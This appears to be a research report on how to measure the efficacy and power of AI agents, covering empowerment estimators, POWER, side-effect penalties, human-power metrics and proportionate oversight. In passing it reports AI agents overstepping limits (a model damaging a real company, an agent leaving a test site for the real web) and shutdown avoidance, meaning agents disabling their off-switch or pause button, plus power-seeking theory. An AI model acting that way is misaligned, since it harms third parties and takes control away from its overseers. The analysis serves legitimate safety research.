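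Klyubin and colleagues count only effects that the agent can perceive, because they wanted a general internal motive that could guide an animal or a robot. This restriction suits efficacy less well, since the measure would miss the effect of an agent that poisoned a river but had no sensor in the water. An assessor would do better to measure changes in the environment itself.

An agent's beliefs about its effects may also be wrong. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, damaged a real company while assuming that the company was part of an exercise. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which depends on how the environment really responds, from subjective empowerment, which depends on how the agent believes the environment responds. Because of such errors, only objective empowerment is suitable for grading efficacy.

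### The proposed cut-offs

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest grading control with an empowerment variable $\eta$ that runs from 0 to 1. An agent that only observes has an $\eta$ close to 0. Control counts as constrained when $\eta$ is below 0.33, intermediate from 0.33 up to 0.67, and comprehensive from 0.67 to 1. They give no reason for putting the boundaries at thirds.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute the variable to Klyubin and colleagues, whose measure can exceed 1. In one of that team's experiments, an agent with a 20-point sensor reached 4.322 bits, which is $\log_2 20$. An assessor would have to convert bits to a scale from 0 to 1 before using the cut-offs, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't explain how.

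One obvious method is to divide by the most information the agent's choice could carry, which is the logarithm of the number of actions:

$$\eta = \frac{\mathfrak{E}}{\log_2 |A|}.$$

The faulty lamp switch has two actions, so it scores $0.53/1 = 0.53$, which is intermediate. Repairing it raises the score to 1, which is comprehensive. On the efficacy matrix, comprehensive control of a physical environment is E.5, so a working light switch would get the same grade as a controller of critical infrastructure.

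This method also lets a manufacturer lower an agent's score without making it less powerful. Suppose the four-button agent gets twelve more buttons, each duplicating one of the originals. It can still open only the same four doors, so its empowerment stays at 2 bits, but its score falls from $2/2 = 1$ to $2/\log_2 16 = 0.5$.

The number of steps matters too. Klyubin and colleagues allow the agent several actions in a row before checking the result. Take a robot on a large tiled floor that can move one tile in any of four directions or stay where it is:

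| Moves | Tiles it can reach | Empowerment | $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 1.00 |
| 5 | 61 | 5.93 bits | 0.51 |
| 11 | 265 | 8.05 bits | 0.32 |

With more time, the robot can reach more places, but its grade drops from comprehensive to constrained because many sequences of moves end on the same tile.

Dividing by the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible states of the environment would avoid both problems, but the score would then depend on the environment's size. The working light switch would score 1 in a room with one lamp and 0.1 in a house with ten, because ten lamps have $2^{10}$ possible states. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the agent and its environment together, for a given time horizon and level of detail. Assessors would have to agree on the time horizon and level of detail before they could compare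 two agents.

### Why stakes need a separate term

Empowerment counts outcomes without regard to how much they matter, and no conversion would solve this larger problem. A reliable switch has an empowerment of 1 bit whether it controls a bedside lamp or a reactor's cooling pumps. If an assessor counted each possible group of recipients as a different outcome, the shop's email assistant, with 50,000 customers on its list, would have 50,000 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit for the reactor switch.

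Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use empowerment only for the level of control and rely on the type of environment to reflect the stakes. But their physical category includes both the lamp and the reactor, so an assessor would need a separate estimate of how much harm the agent could cause. Recording that estimate beside the number of bits would be safer than multiplying the two, because multiplying could let thousands of bits of trivial choice outweigh one bit of control over a reactor.

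### Estimating empowerment for language-model agents

Calculating empowerment requires the probability of every result of every action, which is easy for a lamp but impractical for an agent that can type any sentence into a website. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) introduces EELMA, a method that estimates "effective empowerment" from records of what agents did. This is a version of the measure that *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) proposed for training AI assistants.

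Effective empowerment drops the maximum and uses the actions that the agent tends to choose:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{P(s_*\mid s,a)}{P(s_*\mid s)}\right].$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the agent's action and $s_*$ is a later state. The numerator is the probability of the later state given the action, and the denominator is its probability given only the current state and the agent's usual behaviour. If an action makes the later state four times as likely as it would otherwise be, it contributes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the situations the agent meets.

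EELMA first converts each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Without this step, a program that counted outcomes directly would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different places. When Song and colleagues reworded the descriptions in a simple grid game, direct counting had a typical error of 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 for EELMA.

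EELMA then uses contrastive training, in which neural networks learn to pick out what the agent really saw later from a batch that also contains observations from other runs. They do this both with and without the agent's action as an input. If the action makes the real observation much easier to pick out, it had a lot of influence. Each network score approximates, on a logarithmic scale, how much likelier the observation is than usual, so subtracting the score without the action from the score with it approximates the logarithm in the formula. Some of the estimates are negative, which is an error because mutual information can't be negative.

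Song and colleagues checked EELMA on two text games small enough for them to calculate effective empowerment by counting. In one, the agent moves among boxes on a grid. The other is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three rods. Across positions, the Spearman's rank correlation between the estimated and counted values was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means that both put the positions in the same order. This is good evidence that EELMA estimates effective empowerment in small games, but not that effective empowerment measures efficacy.

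### Results on websites and in customer service

Song and colleagues mainly tested whether effective empowerment could serve as a proxy for an agent's general ability. They used WebArena, a set of imitation websites, and four models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. Their performance score gives more credit for finishing a task quickly. The table gives the effective empowerment estimates, in bits, for the three OpenAI models.

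| Imitation website | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab (code hosting) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Reddit (forum) | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Shop | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Shop administration | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

Empowerment and performance had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 on GitLab, Reddit and shop administration. They had no clear relationship on the shop site, perhaps because the tasks depended on reasoning about prices rather than reaching the right pages. Across all 16 combinations of model and website, the correlation was only 0.39. With so few combinations, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in seven.

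The relationship also depends on the measure of performance. On the Reddit site, o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o-mini 5%, yet o3 had slightly lower empowerment. On average, o3 took more steps than GPT-4o, which lowered its performance score but not its success rate.

Qwen2.5 left the imitation Reddit in 41% of its runs, often for the real one. It did badly at its tasks, but the variety of pages it visited raised its empowerment. Song and colleagues describe this increase as artificial. The increase would be a useful warning to someone assessing efficacy, because an agent that leaves a test site may be able to affect real people.

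They also tried EELMA on τ-bench, a customer-service test in which agents use software tools. On airline tasks, three sizes of Qwen2.5 had empowerment of 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74, in the same order as their performance. On retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3% to 7% of the time, the order reversed. The smaller models made invalid tool calls and got varied error messages, which EELMA counted as influence. The correlation between empowerment and performance was 0.71 across the six results, but six is too few to establish much. An error message doesn't change a customer's order, so a measure of efficacy would have to track the orders and accounts rather than the text the tools return.

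EELMA may be more useful for detecting when an agent gains access to something. Song and colleagues changed the shop administration site so that agents had to find a username and password on another page and log in. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average and invalid attempts scored −0.094, without anyone having labelled logging in as important. A monitor could alert the agent's owner to such a jump, but the owner would still have to check whether the login gave access to something important, such as a payroll system.

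### What an agent could do and what it tends to do

The maximum in the original definition makes a large difference. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, explain that it assumes a controller that is free to choose any action, whatever the agent's usual strategy. Classical empowerment therefore describes what the environment and the available actions allow. Effective empowerment follows the agent's own policy, meaning its tendency to choose each action in each situation. The four-button agent shows how far apart the two can be:

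| Behaviour of the four-button agent | Classical | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Presses all four buttons equally often | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Presses one button 85% of the time and the others 5% each | 2 bits | 0.85 bits |
| Always presses the same button | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Always presses the same button, after someone removes one of the others | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |

Effective empowerment depends on the agent's policy, so it rises and falls with the agent's skill. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The agents had the same moves available, so their classical empowerment did not change. In another experiment, when the researchers made the games harder by adding boxes or disks, the agents' effective empowerment fell further below the classical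 maximum, and their performance fell too.

An efficacy score based on effective empowerment would therefore include much of the model's capability. It could also be low for a dangerous agent whose behavior is fixed. A payments agent that sent the company's whole balance to a thief every time it ran would have an effective empowerment of zero, because its action would never vary.

Classical empowerment has the opposite fault, since it includes action sequences that the agent would never find. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the Zero Energy test, but it could in principle have typed the commands that worked for the Astra models, so if it had the same access, its classical empowerment was equal to theirs.

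The classical version better matches potential impact, as an upper limit on what a deployment allows, while the effective version is more useful for comparing how agents behave within that limit. Song and colleagues note that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, so an assessor would need other evidence for a chatbot that works mainly by persuasion.

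### Influence without the power to reach a goal

Having many options is not the same as being able to get what one wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, explore the difference for a person whom an AI system is helping. Their measure of attainment is the probability that the person would reach each possible goal if they pursued it. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and what happens, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. They prove that

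$$\text{attainment floor} \leq \text{goal revelation} \leq \text{realised influence} \leq \text{empowerment}.$$

If people usually get what they want, an observer can infer a good deal about their goals from the results. The attainment floor is the least goal revelation that a given level of attainment guarantees. Realised influence is the information that a person's actual behaviour passes through their actions to the environment. Empowerment is the most information that any behaviour could pass this way, so realised influence can't exceed it. But high empowerment doesn't guarantee high realised influence, and neither guarantees a high attainment floor.

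Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate this with a person who has one of four goals and three moves to reach it. One version of the system gives the person seven switches unrelated to any of the goals. At each move the person can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are $8^3 = 512$ possible sequences of events. The empowerment is therefore 9 bits, even though the person can't reach any of the goals.

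The other version freezes the switches and lets the person reach whichever goal they choose. Only 13 sequences are possible, because the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three moves, or none. Empowerment is $\log_2 13$, or about 3.70 bits. An assistant built to maximise the person's empowerment would choose the useless switches.

Goal revelation would rank these two versions correctly, but it can be just as high for a device that never does what its user wants. Suppose a remote control with two buttons does what its user wants 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing. The result reveals 0.9 bits about what the user wanted. If someone swaps the two buttons' functions, an observer who knows about the swap can still learn 0.9 bits from the result, but the user, who keeps pressing the same buttons as before, never gets the right result.

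These examples are contrived, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Empowerment and goal revelation agreed on the best state 57.8% of the time, while goal revelation and the attainment floor agreed 41.8% of the time. Random picks would agree only 2% of the time, so the measures are clearly related. But the simulation made agreement easier than it would normally be, because every possible outcome was one of the person's possible goals, whereas most real environments can change in many ways that nobody cares about.

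The same reasoning applies to an AI agent's efficacy. Instead of measuring empowerment, an assessor could list the outcomes that matter and estimate how likely the agent would be to bring about each one if it tried. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a formula from earlier work by Heitzig and Potham to combine such probabilities into one score:

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta},$$

where $C_g$ is the probability of reaching goal $g$, and a larger $\zeta$ gives more weight to goals that the agent can reach reliably. An agent that could certainly reach any of four goals would score $\log_2 4 = 2$. The formula weights all goals equally, so an assessor would still have to account separately for how much worse it is to erase a hospital's records than to dim a lamp.

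## Can power, reachability or attainable utility measure efficacy?

Reinforcement learning researchers have developed three measures that relate more directly to goals and outcomes than empowerment does. POWER measures how well an agent could pursue many different goals from its current position. Relative reachability measures how many situations an action puts out of reach. Attainable utility measures how an action changes the agent's prospects of achieving a chosen set of goals. Any of them could inform an efficacy grade, but an assessor would first have to decide which outcomes matter.

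### A robot and a vase

All three measures rely on a Markov decision process, a simplified model of an agent and its surroundings. A state is one way the world can be, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. The model gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function assigns each state a number for how desirable it is. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects the most reward over time.

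Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward one step away counts for 99% of an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-0.99) = 100$.

Suppose a dusting robot stands beside a vase. This world has two states, "intact" and "broken". While the vase is intact, the robot can leave it alone or break it. A broken vase stays broken whatever the robot does.

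### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They wanted to settle whether the fear that intelligent agents will seek power has a mathematical basis or comes from imagining machines as people. Their formula, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, is

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

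Here $V_R^*(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward that an agent could collect from state $s$ under the reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for already being in $s$, because the agent cannot control it. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over many possible reward functions.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the vase is broken, the robot gets the reward for "broken" forever, which averages 1/2. If the vase is intact, the robot can settle in whichever state has the higher reward, and the higher of two such numbers averages 2/3. Breaking the vase therefore lowers the robot's POWER from 2/3 to 1/2. These figures hold for any discount factor because the robot can reach either state in one step.

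Turner and colleagues proved theorems about optimal policies, without training any agents, and applied them to cases such as Pac-Man. In one position, a ghost kills the player if the player goes left, while other directions keep thousands of lasting outcomes open. For any reward function that makes the "game over" state best, swapping rewards between states produces other functions that make staying alive best. An agent that maximises its average reward will therefore avoid dying under most reward functions, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own scoring.

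POWER's scale is awkward for scoring efficacy. The robot gets 1/2 when the vase is broken, even though it can no longer change anything, so an agent that only observes would also get 1/2. An assessor could fix this by subtracting 1/2 from every score.

The crowding of POWER values near 1 is harder to fix. With little discounting, an agent that can choose among $n$ lasting states has a POWER of about $n/(n+1)$. Ten breakable vases have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible arrangements, which gives a POWER of 0.9990. Breaking one vase halves the number of arrangements to 512 but lowers POWER only to 0.9981.

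POWER also assumes optimal play, so two agents with the same access get the same score even if only one has the skill to use it. The same is true of classical empowerment. An appendix to Turner and colleagues' paper relaxes this assumption, but an assessor using that version would need to know how well the agent plays.

### Relative reachability

A robot that carries a box across a room should not smash a vase on the way, even if nobody told it to avoid vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, address this problem by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward:

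$$\text{total reward} = r - \beta\, d(s; s').$$

Here $r$ is the agent's reward for its task, $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, and $d$ measures how far the current state $s$ is from a baseline state $s'$. The penalty should be large enough to make it worth going around the vase, but small enough that a robot can still break eggs to make an omelette.

Their measure of deviation is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the model:

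$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

$R(s;x)$ here is reachability, not reward. Without discounting, it is the probability that the agent can ever get from $s$ to $x$. If the robot does nothing, it can still reach both "intact" and "broken". After it breaks the vase, it can reach only "broken". It can no longer reach one of the two states, so the penalty is $(1+0)/2 = 1/2$.

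A simpler measure than relative reachability depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. It gives the maximum penalty of 1 for any irreversible change, whether the robot breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability does distinguish between amounts of damage, but less so as the damage grows. In a room full of vases, each one broken halves the number of reachable arrangements, so the penalty for breaking $k$ vases is $1 - 2^{-k}$. The penalty is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten, so breaking ten vases is penalized almost as much as breaking a hundred.

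Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalties in gridworlds, which are small games played on a board of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a customer while the agent heads for a goal elsewhere. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because letting the customer eat it would have been irreversible.

In another game, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would otherwise destroy it. Here the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The agent collected its reward and, under several versions of the penalty, then put the vase back on the belt, where it broke as it would have in the baseline.

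Both problems disappeared with a "stepwise" baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Relative reachability with this baseline performed well in these games and in a third about pushing a box. The baseline can still fail elsewhere. If a robot is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so the penalty for spilling coffee in the car would be zero.

### Attainable utility preservation

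*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) addresses the problem that designers often specify the wrong reward. If a factory robot smashes an expensive machine, the designers can correct its reward afterwards, but that doesn't repair the machine. The paper's method, attainable utility preservation, penalises the agent for changing its ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals, which needn't include the goal the designers intended.

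Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal $i$ if it takes action $a$ now and plays optimally afterwards. If $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, then

$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The designer multiplies this by a weight $\lambda$ and subtracts it from the task reward.

Suppose the only auxiliary goal is "keep the vase intact", which gives a reward of 1 for every step the vase is whole, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The robot can collect 100 if it does nothing, but only 1, for the present step, if it breaks the vase. Breaking the vase lowers the value of the goal by 99, so the penalty is $99/100 = 0.99$.

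If the only goal is "have the vase broken", the robot can collect 99 by breaking it now or 98.01 by waiting one step, so the penalty is only about 0.01. With both goals, the penalty is $99.99/198.01$, or about 0.505, close to the 1/2 from relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, attainable utility with one auxiliary goal per state generalises relative reachability.

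Turner and colleagues tested the method with randomly generated auxiliary goals in five gridworlds. In these, an agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, rescue a vase and then let it break, or interfere with a moving pallet. The full method got the best outcome in all five gridworlds, while an ordinary learning agent did so in two. As few as five random goals were enough in the crate gridworld, which suggests that actions that ruin one goal often ruin many others.

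The off-switch game shows why the penalty covers gains in attainable utility as well as losses. An agent that avoids shutdown becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a version that penalised only losses let the agent disable the switch. The size of the penalty also depends on how long the comparison runs. The agent had two steps in which to disable the switch, so doing nothing for one step barely reduced its attainable utility, and the unscaled penalty for disabling the switch immediately was only 1. If the comparison continues until shutdown, the penalty becomes $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at the discount factor used, $\gamma = 0.996$.

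This design is better suited to making an agent cautious than to measuring its efficacy. When the agent in the crate game reaches its goal, the game ends and it can no longer pursue anything, which gives a penalty of 1. Reaching the goal therefore gets a larger penalty than breaking the vase does in any of the examples above.

### From a penalty to a score for an agent

POWER rates an agent's position, assuming the agent acts optimally. Relative reachability compares a state with a baseline, and attainable utility compares an action with doing nothing. An assessor could use either penalty to grade an agent by taking the largest value that any permitted sequence of actions could produce within a fixed time. On relative reachability, the dusting robot would score 1/2 and a camera that can only watch the vase would score 0. A robot that can only mend a broken vase would also score 1/2, because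 mending the vase puts "broken" out of its reach, and relative reachability counts every lost state whether or not anybody would want it back.

The results depend on choices that have nothing to do with the robot:

| Measure | Choice | Result of breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|
| POWER | Random rewards from 0 to 1 | Falls by 1/6 |
| POWER | Only "intact" has a reward | Falls by 1 |
| POWER | Only "broken" has a reward | No change |
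| Relative reachability | The vase would have stayed intact | 0.5 |
| Relative reachability | The vase would have fallen anyway | 0 |
| Relative reachability | The model has nine places for an intact vase and one state for a broken one | 0.9 |
| Attainable utility | The goal is to keep the vase intact | 0.99 |
| Attainable utility | The goal is to keep a lamp on | 0 |

None of the three measures reflects stakes by itself. If the robot could erase a hospital's only patient records instead of breaking a vase, a two-state model would give the same figures. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state by how much people value being able to reach it, and learning the weights from human feedback. An assessor who had such weights would already have done much of the work of grading efficacy.

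All three also need a model of the environment, or enough experience to learn one. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is over a million pairs for ten vases, and Krakovna and colleagues consider it impractical beyond gridworlds. Attainable utility needs only one value function per auxiliary goal, so it should be easier to scale. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends it to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts $\lambda$ during use to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This makes the penalty more practical, but $\lambda$ controls an agent's caution rather than how much it could do.

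Oberman, who models how reliance on an advice-only AI grows, proposes a measure that already takes a maximum over everything the AI could do. The measure compares the discounted time the world spends in each combination of state and human action with and without the AI's influence. The score, from 0 to 1, is the largest difference the AI could cause.

Suppose a vase's owner would normally leave it alone but follows the AI's advice a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, and the AI advises breaking the vase at every step. Applying Oberman's definition gives

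$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the score is about 0.92, compared with 1 for an AI that the owner always obeys. The score is high even though the owner ignores 90% of the advice, because the vase only has to break once. A fixed discount for acting through a person, as in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy matrix, would therefore be too large when the AI can keep trying and the harm is irreversible.

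### Being able to and wanting to

Philosophers have criticised the theorems about POWER, mainly because people use them to predict that AI systems will try to take control. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines the theorems themselves. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad gives the example that money would help with many goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law. An AI system with several goals might hold back for similar reasons.

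The vase example also shows that POWER is a poor predictor of behaviour. With random rewards, "broken" has the higher reward in half of all cases, and an optimal robot would then break the vase even though doing so lowers its POWER. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a more striking example, in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Similarly, most travellers will avoid a railway hub that serves three towns if two of those towns also have a faster direct train.

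These objections barely affect POWER as a measure of efficacy, because efficacy concerns what an agent could do. A locksmith who would never burgle a house can still open its front door. The objections would matter if an assessor took a high score as evidence that an agent was likely to misbehave.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that no notion of power with this property can rank every pair of options. This is a problem for measuring efficacy by power, because the ranking sometimes depends on what the agent ultimately wants. For example, an agent that controls a company's payroll has more power over money than one that controls its heating, but less over whether the pipes freeze. Tarsney expects the problem to shrink for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

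POWER ranks every pair of positions, but only because somebody has chosen a distribution of rewards. Oberman objects to that dependence and calls one position at least as powerful as another only if it allows every future the other allows. Some positions then can't be ranked against each other, such as those of a rich person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can travel.

For efficacy, an assessor who knows which outcomes would matter to the people affected can close many of these gaps without knowing the agent's goals. A hospital can decide that losing its records is worse than losing its heating for an hour, whatever the agent prefers. The score would then depend on the hospital's priorities, and another hospital with different priorities could reasonably rank the same two agents in the opposite order.

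### Measuring the power of other people

A robot can keep its own options open while taking away someone else's. Suppose it locks the vase in a cabinet and keeps the key. Undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of 0 because the robot can still reach every state, but the vase's owner can no longer do anything with it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) makes the same general objection, that attainable utility and reachability describe what an agent's actions rule out from the agent's own perspective, not what people can do.

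*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) measures a person's power by how reliably they could attain each of many possible goals. It uses the formula that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues later adopted, with $\zeta = 2$. An owner who can choose between an intact vase and a broken one has $\log_2(1^2+1^2) = 1$ bit of power. After the robot breaks the vase or locks it away, the owner is certain of one outcome and has no chance of the other, which gives $\log_2(1^2+0^2) = 0$ bits.

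Heitzig and Potham combine several people's scores with a rule that protects those with the least power. In its basic form, a person with $W$ bits contributes $2^{-W}$ to a total that the robot tries to keep low. Two people with 1 bit each contribute $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$. If one of them loses that bit, that person alone contributes 1, so no gain for the other can bring the total back down to 1. If the score were the sum of everyone's bits, a large enough gain for one person would make up for the other's loss.

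In one experiment, a robot was trained to increase human power in a gridworld where a locked door blocked a person's way. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The experiment used only one small layout, so it shows that the measure can produce helpful behaviour but not that it will do so reliably.

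Their theoretical analysis also found some unwelcome incentives. A robot that considered itself very useful might disable its own pause button, because people would lose power without its help. It might also mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them achieve more.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied people whom an assistant isn't trying to help. They define bystander disempowerment as

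$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A),$$

where $J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, $\pi_A$ is the assistant's learned policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, in their experiments one that acts at random. A positive value means that the bystander's actions make less difference with the trained assistant than with the random one. The measure can detect harm that reachability misses, because a state may remain reachable only through somebody else's actions.

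The researchers generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid and trained the assistants to help one user. Some assistants tried to increase the user's empowerment, while others inferred the user's goal and worked towards it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant could do | Increase the user's empowerment | Infer the user's goal |
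|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them didn't help the user. When the assistant was able to freeze the bystander, the layout with the most disempowerment was one where it froze them whenever they tried to move near the user.

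These rates measure how often bystanders lost influence, not how much they lost. If any decrease counts, as in the definition, an assistant with no systematic effect would do worse than the random one in about half of the layouts, so only the 96% is clearly alarming. The random baseline may also explain part of the 27%, since a random assistant that can freeze people presumably does so fairly often, which makes it easier to beat.

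Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where an assistant trained only for the user had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less reward as a result.

The two assistants in each row of the table had the same abilities and differed only in their objectives. $D_B$ therefore measures what an assistant does with its power, which makes it closer to realized impact than to efficacy. To grade efficacy, an assessor would look for the policy that leaves the bystander with the least influence. Both assistants in the bottom row would then get the same grade, because either one could freeze the bystander at any time.

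## How should human oversight scale with the consequences of an agent's actions?

An organisation can grade an agent once, before it starts work, or grade each action just before the agent takes it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy grade describes a whole agent in its deployment, whereas a consequence level describes how much harm a single action could do if it went wrong.

The furniture company needs to grade both its payments agent and the agent's individual actions. It can use the agent's E.4 grade to decide how thoroughly to test the agent, which logins to give it and who is responsible for it. But most of the agent's actions are harmless, such as opening an invoice. If a bookkeeper had to approve every action, a payment to a fraudster would arrive among hundreds of requests to open invoices, and the bookkeeper might approve it out of habit. Grading only the actions can miss a harmful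 combination. If the agent updates a supplier's bank details on Monday and pays that supplier's usual invoice on Friday, each action is routine, but together they may send the money to a thief.

### The case for proportionate oversight

People have limited time to check an agent's work, and checking slows the work down. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) point out that waiting for an expert can do harm in a medical emergency, and argue that oversight should be proportionate to risk. For low-risk work, they recommend that a person monitor the system and step in when something goes wrong. Their example is software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in a clinical trial and passes on any it can't handle. For riskier work, a person should check individual decisions, such as which patients may join the trial. In the most sensitive cases, people should keep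 final authority over the whole system.

Kandikatla and Radeljić also quote Green, who wrote in 2022 that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions". Green worried that a nominal human check would legitimise governments' use of faulty algorithms, and preferred oversight by institutions. If Green is right, having a person review the most dangerous actions may only make them look safer. But an organisation can also respond to higher stakes with stricter tests, lower spending limits or a ban.

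The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", in the European Commission's text of *Article 14*. This requirement won't apply before December 2027. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, an unofficial annotated copy.

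The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it in a safe state. Stopping it safely takes some planning, because interrupting a payroll agent halfway through its run, for example, may leave half the staff unpaid.

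Article 14 doesn't explain how to combine risk, autonomy and context, or how much oversight is enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it a continuing challenge to define when oversight is "effective", or when overseers understand a system's limitations well enough.

The article is more precise about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate checks catch more false matches. For example, if each person independently catches 70% of them, the chance that at least one person catches a given false match is $1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$, compared with 0.7 if the second person just trusts the first.

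### Influence and consequence

Drug regulators and engineers have a more specific method for deciding how far to trust a computer model. They assess the model's risk by rating its influence (how much it contributes to a decision compared with other evidence) and the consequence of a wrong decision. NIBIB, a US biomedical engineering institute, describes this method in the engineering standard ASME V&V 40. ICH's *General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), an international guideline for drug regulators, uses the same two ratings.

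The US Food and Drug Administration has proposed the method for AI in a draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. BioSpace's *FDA's New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement* describes the agency's example of an AI model that decides whether each participant in a drug trial may go home or must stay in hospital. The model's influence is high because the decision is based on the model alone. The consequence is high because a participant wrongly sent home could have a life-threatening reaction far from treatment. If a doctor also examined every participant, the model's influence would fall, but the consequence of a wrong decision would stay the same.

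Influence accounts for people between the agent and the outcome better than the efficacy matrix's fixed discount of one grade. A diagnostic agent that only makes recommendations has a lot of influence if the doctor has no other evidence, and little if the doctor has a reliable blood test. But influence doesn't help compare the actions of an agent that nobody checks. The agent alone determines each action, so its influence is always at its maximum and only the consequences vary.

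The medical device developer StarFish Medical describes a grid with three levels of influence and three of consequence. Such a grid mainly determines how much evidence a model needs before anyone relies on it, rather than how closely people should watch it afterwards. According to CMAC's *Stage 3*, a guide from a British university research centre, the risk class should determine how credible the model must be and the scope of its testing. The law firm Troutman (2025) summarises the FDA's draft as requiring more regulatory oversight when either influence or consequence increases.

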